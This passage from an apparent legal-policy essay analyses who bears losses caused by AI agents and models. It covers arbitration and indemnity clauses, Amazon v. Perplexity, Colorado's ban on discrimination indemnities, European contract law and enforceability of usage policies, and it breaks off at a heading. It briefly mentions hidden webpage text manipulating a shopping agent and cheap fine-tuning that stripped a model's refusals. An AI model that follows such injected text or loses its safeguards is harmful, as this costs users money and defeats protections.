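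If the user did agree, Patel thinks an unconscionability defense is more likely to succeed than in ordinary online sales. Sellers usually respond that customers could have read the terms, which is less convincing when the customer never visited the page. But the user's absence helps show only procedural unconscionability. Acceptance by software doesn't make an even-handed arbitration clause any harsher, so a court would probably still enforce it.

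The shop can also make an argument that earlier online sellers couldn't. Hardly any human customers read the terms, but an AI agent can read all of them in seconds, and the user could have told it to refuse arbitration or subscriptions. If enough people gave such instructions, terms could eventually affect competition between sellers. For now, the argument depends on users knowing what to ask for. An agent designed to finish a checkout quickly may have read the arbitration clause without telling the user about it.

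The Federal Arbitration Act overrides the public-policy rules a user might invoke against the arbitration clause, but mandatory terms can still help the user challenge the subscription. California, for example, requires a business to get the consumer's affirmative consent to automatic renewal before charging for it. Whether a click by the consumer's software counts as the consumer's own consent is an open question, but it gives the user a stronger argument than any available against the arbitration clause.

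The clause will probably stand, leaving the user with a good claim for a refund of the later charges that they must bring alone, before an arbitrator or in small-claims court. Few people will do that for $40 or $80. Most will cancel and absorb the loss, and the AI company will pay nothing.

### An agent damages a stranger's system

A Claude subscriber paying $20 a month asks an agent to collect prices from a small supplier's website. The agent sends so many requests that the site goes down for a day, costing the supplier $40,000. The supplier has not accepted anyone's terms, so no waiver or liability cap restricts its claim. It can sue the subscriber, Anthropic or both.

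Anthropic's indemnity clause makes the user cover claims related to their use of the service and its actions, including legal fees, without an upper limit. If the supplier recovered $40,000 from Anthropic, Anthropic could demand all of it from the subscriber. If the subscriber sued Anthropic for the same accident, the cap would limit the claim to $120.

The indemnity is the most vulnerable clause in the three cases. The subscriber may not need to argue unconscionability, since California courts generally do not read a broad indemnity as covering a company's own active negligence unless the wording is explicit. If the judge did read it that way, the contrast between $120 and an unlimited sum would be strong evidence of one-sidedness, and few people would expect a $20 subscription to make them the insurer of an AI company. Anthropic could argue that it cannot watch what millions of users ask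 for, but that hardly justifies an indemnity for harm caused by the agent's own defects, as opposed to harm the user intended. California law also sets a narrower limit on public policy grounds, voiding a promise to indemnify someone for a future act which that person knows to be unlawful.

Without the indemnity, the loss would fall according to fault. Asking for a list of prices is not careless, so Anthropic would bear the loss if the supplier could show that the agent had no sensible limit on its requests. If the subscriber had told the agent to ignore the site's limits, the subscriber would be directly liable to the supplier, so striking out the indemnity would offer little protection. Removing the cap would not change who pays in either case, because the subscriber's own losses are not in dispute.

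### Websites that bar agents

Some websites use their terms to keep out other companies' agents. Under Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), only agents that both the customer and the retailer have approved may use a customer's account. AI companies have similar rules for their own products. Anthropic generally bars automated access to its consumer service except through its paid API, and Microsoft bars bots from Copilot.

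The main US case concerns Perplexity's Comet browser, whose assistant can shop on Amazon while the user is signed in. Amazon (2025) told Perplexity in a letter of 31 October that purchasing agents "must operate transparently" so that websites can monitor them. Amazon then sued, alleging that the assistant entered customers' accounts without identifying itself and in breach of Amazon's terms, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

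Amazon relied on two hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its California counterpart. On 9 March 2026 a federal trial judge ordered Perplexity to stay out of customers' accounts while the case continued, even though the customers had given permission. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit suspended the order a week later, before it took effect. The Ninth Circuit set the order aside on 4 August.

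The federal Act applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the outcome to how Perplexity's assistant, Comet, works. Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back navigation instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. A court might reach a different conclusion about an agent that runs its browser on the provider's servers.

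The judges limited their ruling to hacking law. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). In the case of the supplier whose website crashed, a court could therefore follow the same reasoning and treat the subscriber as the person who accessed the site, but still hold the AI company responsible for a careless design. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's further attempt to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit went back to the trial court.

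The decision makes website terms more important. The judges said Amazon could still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service". But those terms bind Amazon's customers, and an article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the provisions on agents address users, not companies like Perplexity. Amazon would therefore have to bring most contract claims against its own customers, which it has little reason to do. The law professor Eric Goldman, in a comment below McCarthy's post, worries that more websites will add contractual restrictions and that ordinary people will break them without knowing. He also accepts that website owners need some way to keep out hostile visitors.

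A court's refusal to enforce a ban on agents would achieve little, because Amazon can close a customer's account or block the agent technically without going to court. To protect people who use agents, a legislature would have to create a right to use one, perhaps limited to agents that identify themselves and respect reasonable limits on traffic. That would address the transparency concern in Amazon's letter but not the company's commercial concern, since Amazon has its own agent for buying from other shops and may prefer that customers use it.

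### Voiding "the user is responsible for everything"

A legislature could void any term that makes users responsible for everything their agents do. The main objection is that users choose the task, the permissions and the payment card, and the company cannot know whether a particular purchase was sensible. If users bore none of the risk, some would give agents unlimited access and expect the company to pay for the results.

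How far the objection holds depends on why the agent went wrong.

| What went wrong | Example | Who could most easily have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user gave the wrong instruction | Typing June instead of July | The user |
| The user gave too much access | Connecting a savings account without a spending limit | The user, if limits were easy to set |
| The agent ignored an instruction | Buying a $3,000 ticket despite a $1,000 limit | The AI company |
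| A website manipulated the agent | Hidden text on a page that directs it to buy something | Usually the AI company |
| The agent filled a gap badly | Choosing a non-refundable fare after a request for a cheap one | Either |

The objection is right about the first two rows, but it does not justify the clause in the third and fourth, where the user set sensible limits and the system failed to keep to them. Target's terms already make roughly this distinction. They treat actions "within the scope of your approved permissions" as the customer's own, and Target considers the permissions and the evidence of authorisation when someone disputes an order. A statute could do the same by voiding the responsibility clause only for actions outside the user's instructions and permissions. The company should have to prove what those were, because it is far more likely than the user to have the records.

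Disputes in the last row would be the most common and the hardest to decide. Agency law has a workable test for human agents, which is whether they acted on a reasonable understanding of what the principal wanted. Choosing a non-refundable fare for a trip next week might pass that test, but it would not if the customer had said the dates could change.

A statute that voided only the responsibility clause would not help the traveller with the $3,000 ticket, because the cap would still apply. To help, the statute would also have to void caps and indemnities for the same losses and make the company liable when its agent departs from instructions. Without that liability rule, the traveller would still have to argue about negligence and financial loss.

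Companies would probably respond by making agents ask for approval more often. This would prevent some mistakes, but people who are prompted before every step soon stop reading the prompts. Stern and Greenwood suggest that a customer who had the chance to correct an error but did not has arguably adopted the transaction, so a careless click could put the whole loss back on the user. A statute could prevent this by counting an approval only if the prompt displayed the detail that turned out to be wrong. To be protected, the company would then need a button that read "Paris, France, $3,000, non-refundable" rather than just "Book flight?"

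## Loss-shifting clauses between AI developers and business customers

A statute on AI agents' mistakes could require a travel agency to refund a customer when its AI booking assistant chose the wrong city. The agency would then want the model's developer to share the cost, but whether it could recover anything would depend on their contract. Courts protect businesses from unfavorable contract terms much less than they protect consumers.

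### Why judges usually enforce business terms

US judges generally assume that a business can compare suppliers and buy insurance. The Uniform Commercial Code's presumption against limiting damages for injuries from consumer goods therefore does not cover commercial losses.

The argument that customers with little at stake should not pay for other people's risks applies to businesses too. A developer that charges a few cents for an answer cannot tell whether the customer will use it in a birthday card or a $2 million tender. Under a cap on the developer's liability, the customers with the most at stake must insure themselves or pay for a better contract.

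Courts can enforce limits on a supplier's liability even when the supplier behaved badly. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), a software supplier abandoned a contract for its own financial reasons. The contract excluded consequential damages, except those arising from "willful acts or gross negligence". New York's highest court held that the exception did not cover a deliberate refusal to perform out of financial self-interest, so the supplier was still not liable for consequential damages.

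These reasons apply better to a bank than to a travel agency with six employees. The agency cannot negotiate, and switching will not help much if the next provider has a similar cap. Suppose the agency pays $500 a month for the model behind its booking assistant, and a fault in the model makes the assistant book 40 customers onto the wrong $2,000 trips. The agency refunds $80,000. If the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the agency can recover at most $6,000 from the provider, even if it proves the provider was careless. The agency could cite *A & M Produce*, which was decided in favour of the farm, but few judges have been as generous to a business.

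### What the providers' agreements contain

The table compares the main loss-shifting terms in Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard agreements for business customers. It uses Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026 and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement. According to ConductAtlas (2026), OpenAI has since issued a newer version, effective 1 January 2026.

| Term | OpenAI (May 2025) | Anthropic (November 2026) |
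|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | None. The service comes "as is" |
| Liability cap, for either side | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees |
| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and unpaid fees | Indemnities |
| What the provider covers | Claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property | The same, for paid use |
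| What the customer covers | Claims related to its application, its content or a breach of the agreement | Claims related to its inputs or to uses that break Anthropic's rules |
| Reduction if the provider was at fault | None in the indemnity itself | None owed to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, breach or violation of law |

The caps apply to both sides, but the customer's indemnity is uncapped, so the travel agency could owe OpenAI the full amount of a judgment while recovering at most a year's payments from it. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, covering only claims that relate to something the customer supplied or to a forbidden use. Anthropic can also change its terms on 30 days' notice, so a customer that has built a product on its models must accept the new terms or rebuild.

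The copyright indemnities shift losses from the customer to the developer. If Anthropic's model writes a hotel description for the agency that closely copies a guidebook and the publisher sues, Anthropic must defend the agency and pay any judgment. Google Cloud made a similar promise in 2023, covering claims about both its training data and the output. The promise applies only to listed services. The models covered in Google Cloud's (2026) April list included generally available versions of Gemini, Imagen and Veo.

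These promises have significant exceptions. Anthropic pays nothing to the extent that the claim arises from the agency's changes to the text, from material the agency supplied, or from combining the output with other companies' technology. Almost every finished product involves such a combination, so coverage may depend on whether the combination caused the infringement. OpenAI's service terms exclude customers who switched off or ignored its citation and filtering tools, and give no indemnity for beta services. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that providers generally do not offer this protection to users of free versions.

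A legislature that voided every indemnity in AI contracts would therefore remove one of the few terms that help small deployers. The copyright indemnity also places the loss on the developer, which can prevent it because it chose the training data. The customer usually cannot inspect that data. The same reasoning counts against the indemnity that OpenAI takes from its customers. It makes the agency pay for claims about its application even if they were caused by a fault in the model, which the agency cannot see or repair.

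### Colorado's rule on discrimination

Colorado takes a narrower approach and voids indemnities only for discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026, according to the National Law Review, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It includes software that ranks job applicants if the ranking affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor, even if a manager makes the final choice.

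The act leaves Colorado's existing discrimination law to determine what is unlawful. If a decision made with the software breaks that law, a court can hold both the developer and the deployer liable, and must divide liability between them according to fault. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the act creates no joint and several liability, which would let the victim collect the whole award from either company.

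Section 6-1-1707(7)(a) prevents the parties from changing this division by contract. It covers contracts for using automated technology in these decisions and any other contract between a developer and a deployer. A provision is "contrary to public policy and void" if it would indemnify, defend or hold harmless either company against liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination. The rule also covers provisions that merely have that effect, so a developer cannot avoid it by calling the indemnity a service charge.

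Suppose an employer relies on a vendor's hiring tool when rejecting applicants, and its contract requires it to cover any claim arising from its use of the tool. A court finds that the tool discriminated, awards the applicants $500,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the vendor. Before the act, the employer could have had to pay the full $500,000. Under the act, the vendor bears $300,000 and the employer bears $200,000 for its own share of the fault, perhaps for ignoring warnings or never checking the results.

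The rule also prevents employers from shifting their share of the loss to vendors. A vendor confident in its tool might want to attract customers by promising to cover their entire discrimination liability, but the promise would be void as far as it covered the employer's own $200,000. This seems sensible, because an employer with complete protection would have little reason to check the rankings. However, it does deprive small employers of protection that some vendors might have been willing to offer.

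Three exceptions limit the rule.

A developer can still enforce an indemnity if the deployer used the tool for decisions that the developer never intended, marketed or contracted for. The developer must also have given deployers the documentation the act requires, including intended uses, known limitations and instructions for human review. For example, a vendor might sell software for scheduling interviews, and an employer might use it to reject people. The vendor is not liable under the act for that use anyway, so the exception probably matters most for the vendor's legal costs. It also gives developers a reason to keep their documentation in order.

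The rule leaves a business contract's other commercial terms alone, and these appear to include liability caps. Suppose the employer settles with the applicants for $500,000 and then asks the vendor for $300,000, but the contract caps the vendor's liability at $24,000. The employer can argue that the cap in effect holds the vendor harmless, and the vendor can answer that a cap is another commercial term. It is uncertain which argument would succeed, so an employer would be safer bringing the vendor into the applicants' lawsuit, where the court must divide the fault, than settling alone and trying to recover the money afterwards.

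Either company may buy insurance against these claims. The act does not mention contract terms that require the employer to add the vendor to the employer's policy, which would shift the cost back to the employer.

The rule also covers only Colorado's discrimination law. Many applicants sue under federal law too, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known case about hiring software. Federal law may produce a similar result by itself. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let a property company charge its architect the whole cost of making apartments accessible to disabled people. The judges thought a company that could shift the entire loss would have less reason to obey federal discrimination law. But the case concerned federal housing and disability law, not hiring, and other courts do not have to follow it.

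Most contracts with the makers of general-purpose models may fall outside the act. A company that supplies a component counts as a developer only if it intended, marketed or contracted for the component's use in decisions the act covers, and not if someone built it into a hiring tool without its knowledge. OpenAI might therefore still enforce its indemnity against a vendor that built a hiring tool on its models, while the vendor could no longer pass its own share of the loss to the employer.

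Colorado's attorney general may not be able to enforce the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act when it takes effect, because of xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 law it replaces. According to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the attorney general agreed not to enforce that law or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must file the request within 28 days of the state's formal rulemaking. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* schedules the comment period to end on 26 October. On that date, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and when companies' duties begin.

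The pause should matter less to the rule on indemnities, because an employer can raise section 6-1-1707(7) when a vendor demands payment, and the attorney general has no part in that dispute. A court ruling that the whole act was unconstitutional would matter more.

### What happened in construction

Colorado's legislature had an older example in construction law. An owner hires a general contractor, which hires subcontractors, and each can require the next one down to indemnify it, meaning to cover its losses. A small roofing firm might then have to pay for an accident that the general contractor caused. Most US states have passed statutes that void some of these indemnities.

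The weaker statutes void an indemnity only if the company claiming it was solely at fault. Such a rule would not help the employer in the hiring example, because the vendor was only 60% at fault. Colorado's construction statute, in force since 2007, goes further and voids any promise to cover another company's negligence. The purpose stated in its preamble is to make every construction business financially responsible for the losses it causes.

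General contractors could still require subcontractors to add them to their insurance policies, which had much the same effect as an indemnity. In *Walsh Construction v. Mutual of Enumclaw* (2005), the Oregon Supreme Court held that the state's statute voided this requirement as well when the insurance covered the contractor's own negligence. Colorado's 2007 statute expressly restricts such insurance, and so does a Texas law that took effect in 2012. The new AI act has no matching provision, so Colorado may have to add one, as it did for construction contracts.

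It is much harder to establish whether the construction statutes made sites safer than how companies rewrote their contracts. States adopted the statutes at different times and with different exceptions, while safety regulation and building methods were also changing. Most injured workers also claim through workers' compensation, which usually prevents them from suing their own employer, so many accidents never lead to a claim under an indemnity clause. A careful study would have to compare accident rates in similar states before and after the strongest statutes took effect, and separate general contractors' behaviour from subcontractors'. Without clear results from such a study, the construction laws support the prediction that AI vendors will look for other ways to shift losses, but provide little evidence of how much discrimination Colorado's law will prevent.

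### European control of business terms

The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 applies to the liability caps that Colorado does not restrict. When a business deals on another company's written standard terms, a clause limiting that company's liability for breach of contract must be reasonable, and the company must prove that it is. Judges consider the parties' bargaining strength and, for a cap, whether the company could have insured against the loss.

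In *St Albans City and District Council v. International Computers* (1996), faulty software overstated a town's population, so the council set a local tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000. The courts refused to enforce the cap, partly because the supplier carried £50 million of insurance and the council had little power to negotiate. A small company using a faulty AI tool could make a similar argument. Five years later, in *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson*, the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's limits on liability because two experienced businesses of similar bargaining strength had negotiated the contract.

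The 1977 Act restricts indemnities less. In *Thompson v. T. Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man. The company paid the man's widow and recovered the money from the customer under an indemnity. The Court of Appeal allowed this because the indemnity took nothing from the widow and only determined which company paid. By that reasoning, the vendor in the hiring example could enforce its indemnity in England, since the rejected applicants would get their $500,000 either way.

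German law is stricter. Under section 307 of the Civil Code, judges review standard terms for unfairness even when the customer is a large company. They generally reject clauses that exclude liability for gross negligence or for breaking a central duty of the contract, and clauses that make a customer liable without fault, such as broad indemnities. They also refuse to narrow an invalid clause to make it valid, so a supplier whose liability cap is invalid faces unlimited liability under the ordinary law. A supplier can avoid the review by negotiating the clause, but German courts demand strong evidence that it was open to change. Many large companies choose Swiss law to escape these rules, and the governing parties promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to relax them for contracts between large companies.

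Customers of AI companies may not benefit from either system. Anthropic's terms specify Irish law and arbitration in Dublin for customers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. English and German courts usually uphold such a choice in contracts between businesses. The 1977 Act still applies if a company chose foreign law mainly to evade it, but that motive would be hard to prove against a provider that contracts through an Irish subsidiary.

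Article 13 of the EU Data Act avoids that problem because it also applies in Ireland. It covers terms on data access, data use and liability for breaching data-related duties, in contracts made after 12 September 2025. An unfair term, such as one excluding liability for gross negligence, is not binding if one business imposed it on another. The customer must have tried and failed to negotiate the term, so a travel agency that clicked "accept" without asking for changes may have no claim, even if it knew that asking was pointless. Article 13 would help the agency if the provider misused its customer records, but probably not if the assistant booked the wrong hotel.

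### Can vendors simply charge more?

The price objection to voiding consumers' waivers applies here too, since a vendor can recover the cost through its prices. Suppose the hiring-tool vendor has 200 similar customers and its tool leads to one $500,000 award a year. A $100,000 annual audit would halve the expected awards. The table assumes the vendor passes all its costs on to its customers.

| Situation | Vendor's cost before raising prices | Employers' share of awards | Total cost per employer |
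|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity enforced, no audit | $0 | $500,000 | $2,500 |
| Indemnity void, no audit | $300,000 | $200,000 | $2,500 |
| Indemnity void, audit | $250,000 | $100,000 | $1,750 |

As with consumer waivers, the objection holds if the vendor changes only its price, as in the second row. In the third row, the vendor saves $50,000 by paying for the audit, but the audit would have saved it nothing with the indemnity in force.

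Employers would have demanded the audit anyway if they could tell an audited tool from an unaudited one and knew how often the tool discriminated, because the audit would save each of them $1,250 in expected awards and cost each only $500. A large bank can probably ask for the test results, but a small employer sees only a few dozen applicants a year, too few to reveal anything but the most extreme bias.

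Dividing the liability can also leave the vendor with too little reason to pay for a worthwhile audit. If the audit cost $200,000, it would still be worth buying because it prevents $250,000 of awards a year, but the vendor would save only $150,000 and would not pay for it. Making the vendor liable for the full award would fix that, but it would give employers less reason to supervise the tool.

Insurance need not weaken the vendor's incentive. An insurer that asks for test results before setting the price would do some of the checking that a small employer cannot. In Colorado, a lower liability cap is a more serious loophole than insurance, because the act seems to permit it. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would partly close that loophole by protecting a deployer's right to recover money it paid for the developer's fault.

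Business customers can sometimes protect themselves, so the UK and Data Act rules take into account whether the customer had any power to negotiate. Colorado's rule applies regardless of bargaining power, so even a bank cannot accept the vendor's share of the risk in exchange for a discount. The bank gives up little, since it can still negotiate the price and buy insurance, and both sides avoid a lawsuit over who had bargaining power. The applicants screened by the tool were never part of the bargain, and the number of people it wrongly rejects matters most to them.

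Small deployers still have their own duties under Colorado's act, which has no exemption for small organisations and also covers nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A charity with five employees that uses a hiring tool can refuse to pay for the vendor's discrimination, but it must give applicants notice, explain adverse decisions and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. If it neglects those duties, it may find it harder to persuade a court that the vendor was mostly at fault.

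## Invalidity rules applied to safety clauses

Liability caps and indemnities determine who pays after an AI system causes harm. The same contracts contain terms meant to prevent harm, such as a ban on using a model to build weapons. Those terms would also disappear if legislatures nullified the whole form, as Vardi proposes. Fortnow and Kim's plan to keep the provisions on licensing and use would preserve such bans, but it could also preserve bans on testing a model for dangerous flaws, since companies write those as limits on use too.

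### Usage policies and model licences

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with an AI system. Henderson and Lemley (*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, 2025) found similar bans in the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, including bans on violence, impersonation and harm to children. Developers that publish a model's weights put the limits in the model's licence. An early licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion prohibited using it to give medical advice.

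Companies rely on these terms partly because technical safeguards often fail. Researchers have removed ChatGPT's refusals by spending less than a dollar on OpenAI's customisation service. Some misuse has no technical fix, since a fraudulent email can look identical to an honest one. Companies also don't always try to build a safeguard. When Henderson and his colleagues tested models whose terms forbade unsupervised medical, legal and financial advice, the models gave it anyway.

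### Why the bans may not hold up in court

A software company can normally enforce a licence through copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, so a user who breaks the licence's conditions loses that permission and the company can sue. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI developers mostly cannot do this because they own no copyright in what users receive.

They consider each part of the system in turn. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, which rules out most of a model's output, and developers usually give users whatever rights exist in it. The weights are billions of numbers that an automated process sets, and they work as a method of operation, which copyright does not protect. The developer rarely owns the training data. It probably owns the software that runs the model, but users can run the weights with other software.

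The argument about weights is the most open to dispute. Engineers choose the data and the training method, and a court might find enough human creativity in those choices to protect the weights. Henderson and Lemley answer that engineers control the weights as indirectly as someone typing a prompt controls the output, but they say only that weights are "likely" unprotected.

Without copyright, the developer has to sue for breach of contract, and a contract binds only people who agreed to it. Users often re-upload open models without the original terms, and someone who downloads one of those copies has not agreed to them. Even a user who ticked a box accepting the terms can argue that federal copyright law overrides the contract, because the developer is using it to control the copying of material it does not own.

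Courts disagree about that argument. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence limiting the use of a telephone database that copyright probably did not protect, reasoning that a contract affects only the parties. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Two years later a federal judge in California dismissed similar claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts. He thought X was trying to create a private copyright system.

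Henderson and Lemley expect safety terms to hold up better in court than commercial ones. They imagine a group that uses ChatGPT to write posts for a disinformation campaign. If OpenAI sued the organisers, it could argue that it objected to the deception and the damage to its reputation, not to copying. A judge might well accept that, especially in a circuit that follows *ProCD*.

It is less clear what OpenAI would win. Contract damages would compensate OpenAI for its own loss, and the people the campaign deceived have no contract to sue on. OpenAI would have trouble putting a figure on the harm to its reputation. It could ask a court to order the organisers to stop, but it would first have to find them. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over a breach of its responsible-use terms, even where the misuse was obvious. Microsoft came close in December 2024, when it sued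 a group that had sold access to Microsoft's AI image service so that others could make harmful pictures. But the group had used stolen customer credentials, and Microsoft relied on hacking, racketeering and similar laws rather than breach of contract.

Henderson and Lemley, like Vardi, would rather leave the rules to legislatures, which they think should ban harmful uses directly. They acknowledge the difficulty that the First Amendment prevents US governments from banning much hate speech and disinformation, whereas a private company may refuse to produce it.

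A statute can also strengthen a private term. California's AI Transparency Act makes large providers require their licensees to preserve the hidden labels that identify AI-generated content. A provider that learns of a violation must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone will enforce the contract term. But the act itself also requires the licensee to stop using the system after revocation, so that duty would survive even if the licence were unenforceable as a contract.

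### Suspension needs no judge

A company that runs a model on its own servers can close the account of someone who breaks the rules. OpenAI did this in January 2024 to a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

Invalidity rules barely affect a provider's power to close accounts, just as they barely affect Amazon's power to close a customer's account for using a shopping agent. Suppose a statute voided every usage policy, and OpenAI then closed the account of a user who was writing fraudulent emails. The user would have to sue OpenAI for ending the service, and could hope to recover little more than the unused part of a $20 subscription. A business whose product depends on the model would lose far more, but its contract probably lets the provider suspend service on other grounds and limits damages.

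The enforceability of a safety clause therefore matters most where the developer cannot cut off the user.

| How the customer gets the model | Can the developer see how the customer uses it? | Can the developer stop a forbidden use itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's website or API | Yes, if it monitors accounts | Yes, though the customer may open another account |
| By downloading open weights | Rarely | No |
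| Installed on the customer's secure systems | Often not | Not for the installed version, but it can decline to supply the next one |

The most important dispute over a safety clause so far concerned a model installed on a customer's secure systems.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) was looser than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations. It still banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not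 alter or shut down a model after the department had installed it.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI services contract.

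On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed a few days later.

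Because the department had relied on two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the department had no evidence that the company would sabotage its own model, and that officials had continued to negotiate with the company after calling it a threat. Under her ruling, the department can still end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

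On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block uses the department considered authorised. The judges thus accepted that a developer that insists on a contractual limit might later build it into the product. Judge Lin had found this fear implausible, partly because the department and outside cloud providers test each new model before using it.

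On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision exposes US businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

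Neither court decided whether the two bans were valid contract terms, because nobody had tried to enforce them. The department objected to the bans as a buyer, but it went much further than declining to buy. If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, a developer that insists on a safety clause risks losing one contract and also being excluded from military systems, including those that contractors build.

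### When the buyer's terms replace the developer's

Hegseth's memorandum is an instruction to the department's own staff, so a company can still refuse the wording and lose the sale. Refusing is harder when the developer sells through a contractor. The department obtained Claude through other companies' platforms, and it wanted its contractors and subcontractors to have the same freedom of use. A contractor that accepted Anthropic's policy from its supplier and "any lawful use" from its customer would have to break one of the two agreements. The contractor would probably switch to a model without the restriction.

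Procurement law can also turn a buyer's wording into a mandatory term. Since *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), courts have read into government contracts some clauses that federal regulations require but the parties left out. The doctrine covers only clauses that express an important and well-established procurement policy, so a memorandum from January 2026 would probably not qualify. But if Congress or a formal regulation required "any lawful use", a judge might apply that term even to a contract in which an official had agreed to a developer's ban. Federal contracts already contain a similar rule that makes unenforceable any indemnity in a supplier's standard terms that would commit the government to spending money Congress has not approved.

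Supporters of the department argue that elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools. Thayer (2026), writing for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This argument has force because Anthropic is unelected and can change its usage policy at any time.

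But the people the bans protected took no part in the negotiations. An American whose records the department feeds into an AI system has no contract with Anthropic or the department. Once the surveillance ban goes, that person has only the protection the law provides, and Amodei's point was that the law has gaps. A statute closing those gaps would protect people much better than a policy whose author could neither see nor stop violations. Until a legislature passes one, a government that refuses such clauses removes a weak protection without replacing it.

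### Clauses that keep dangers hidden

Other terms make AI less safe by preventing people from finding or reporting problems, and here refusing enforcement can help outsiders.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements promising never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreements also forbade them to mention this promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to forfeit most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

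The episode helped persuade legislators to act. After the veto of SB 1047, California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making or enforcing a contract that prevents certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can sue over violations and recover their legal fees.

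SB 53 would not have solved Kokotajlo's problem. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not interviews with journalists, so a developer could still try to enforce a promise not to criticise it in public.

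European law goes further on both points. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It applies to all kinds of workers, including contractors and former employees, and nobody can sign away its protections. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger to the public is imminent. The report must concern a breach of the AI Act, though, so the directive would not cover every worry about a model's future abilities. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would also bar waivers of its protections, but Congress has not passed it.

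### Bans on independent testing

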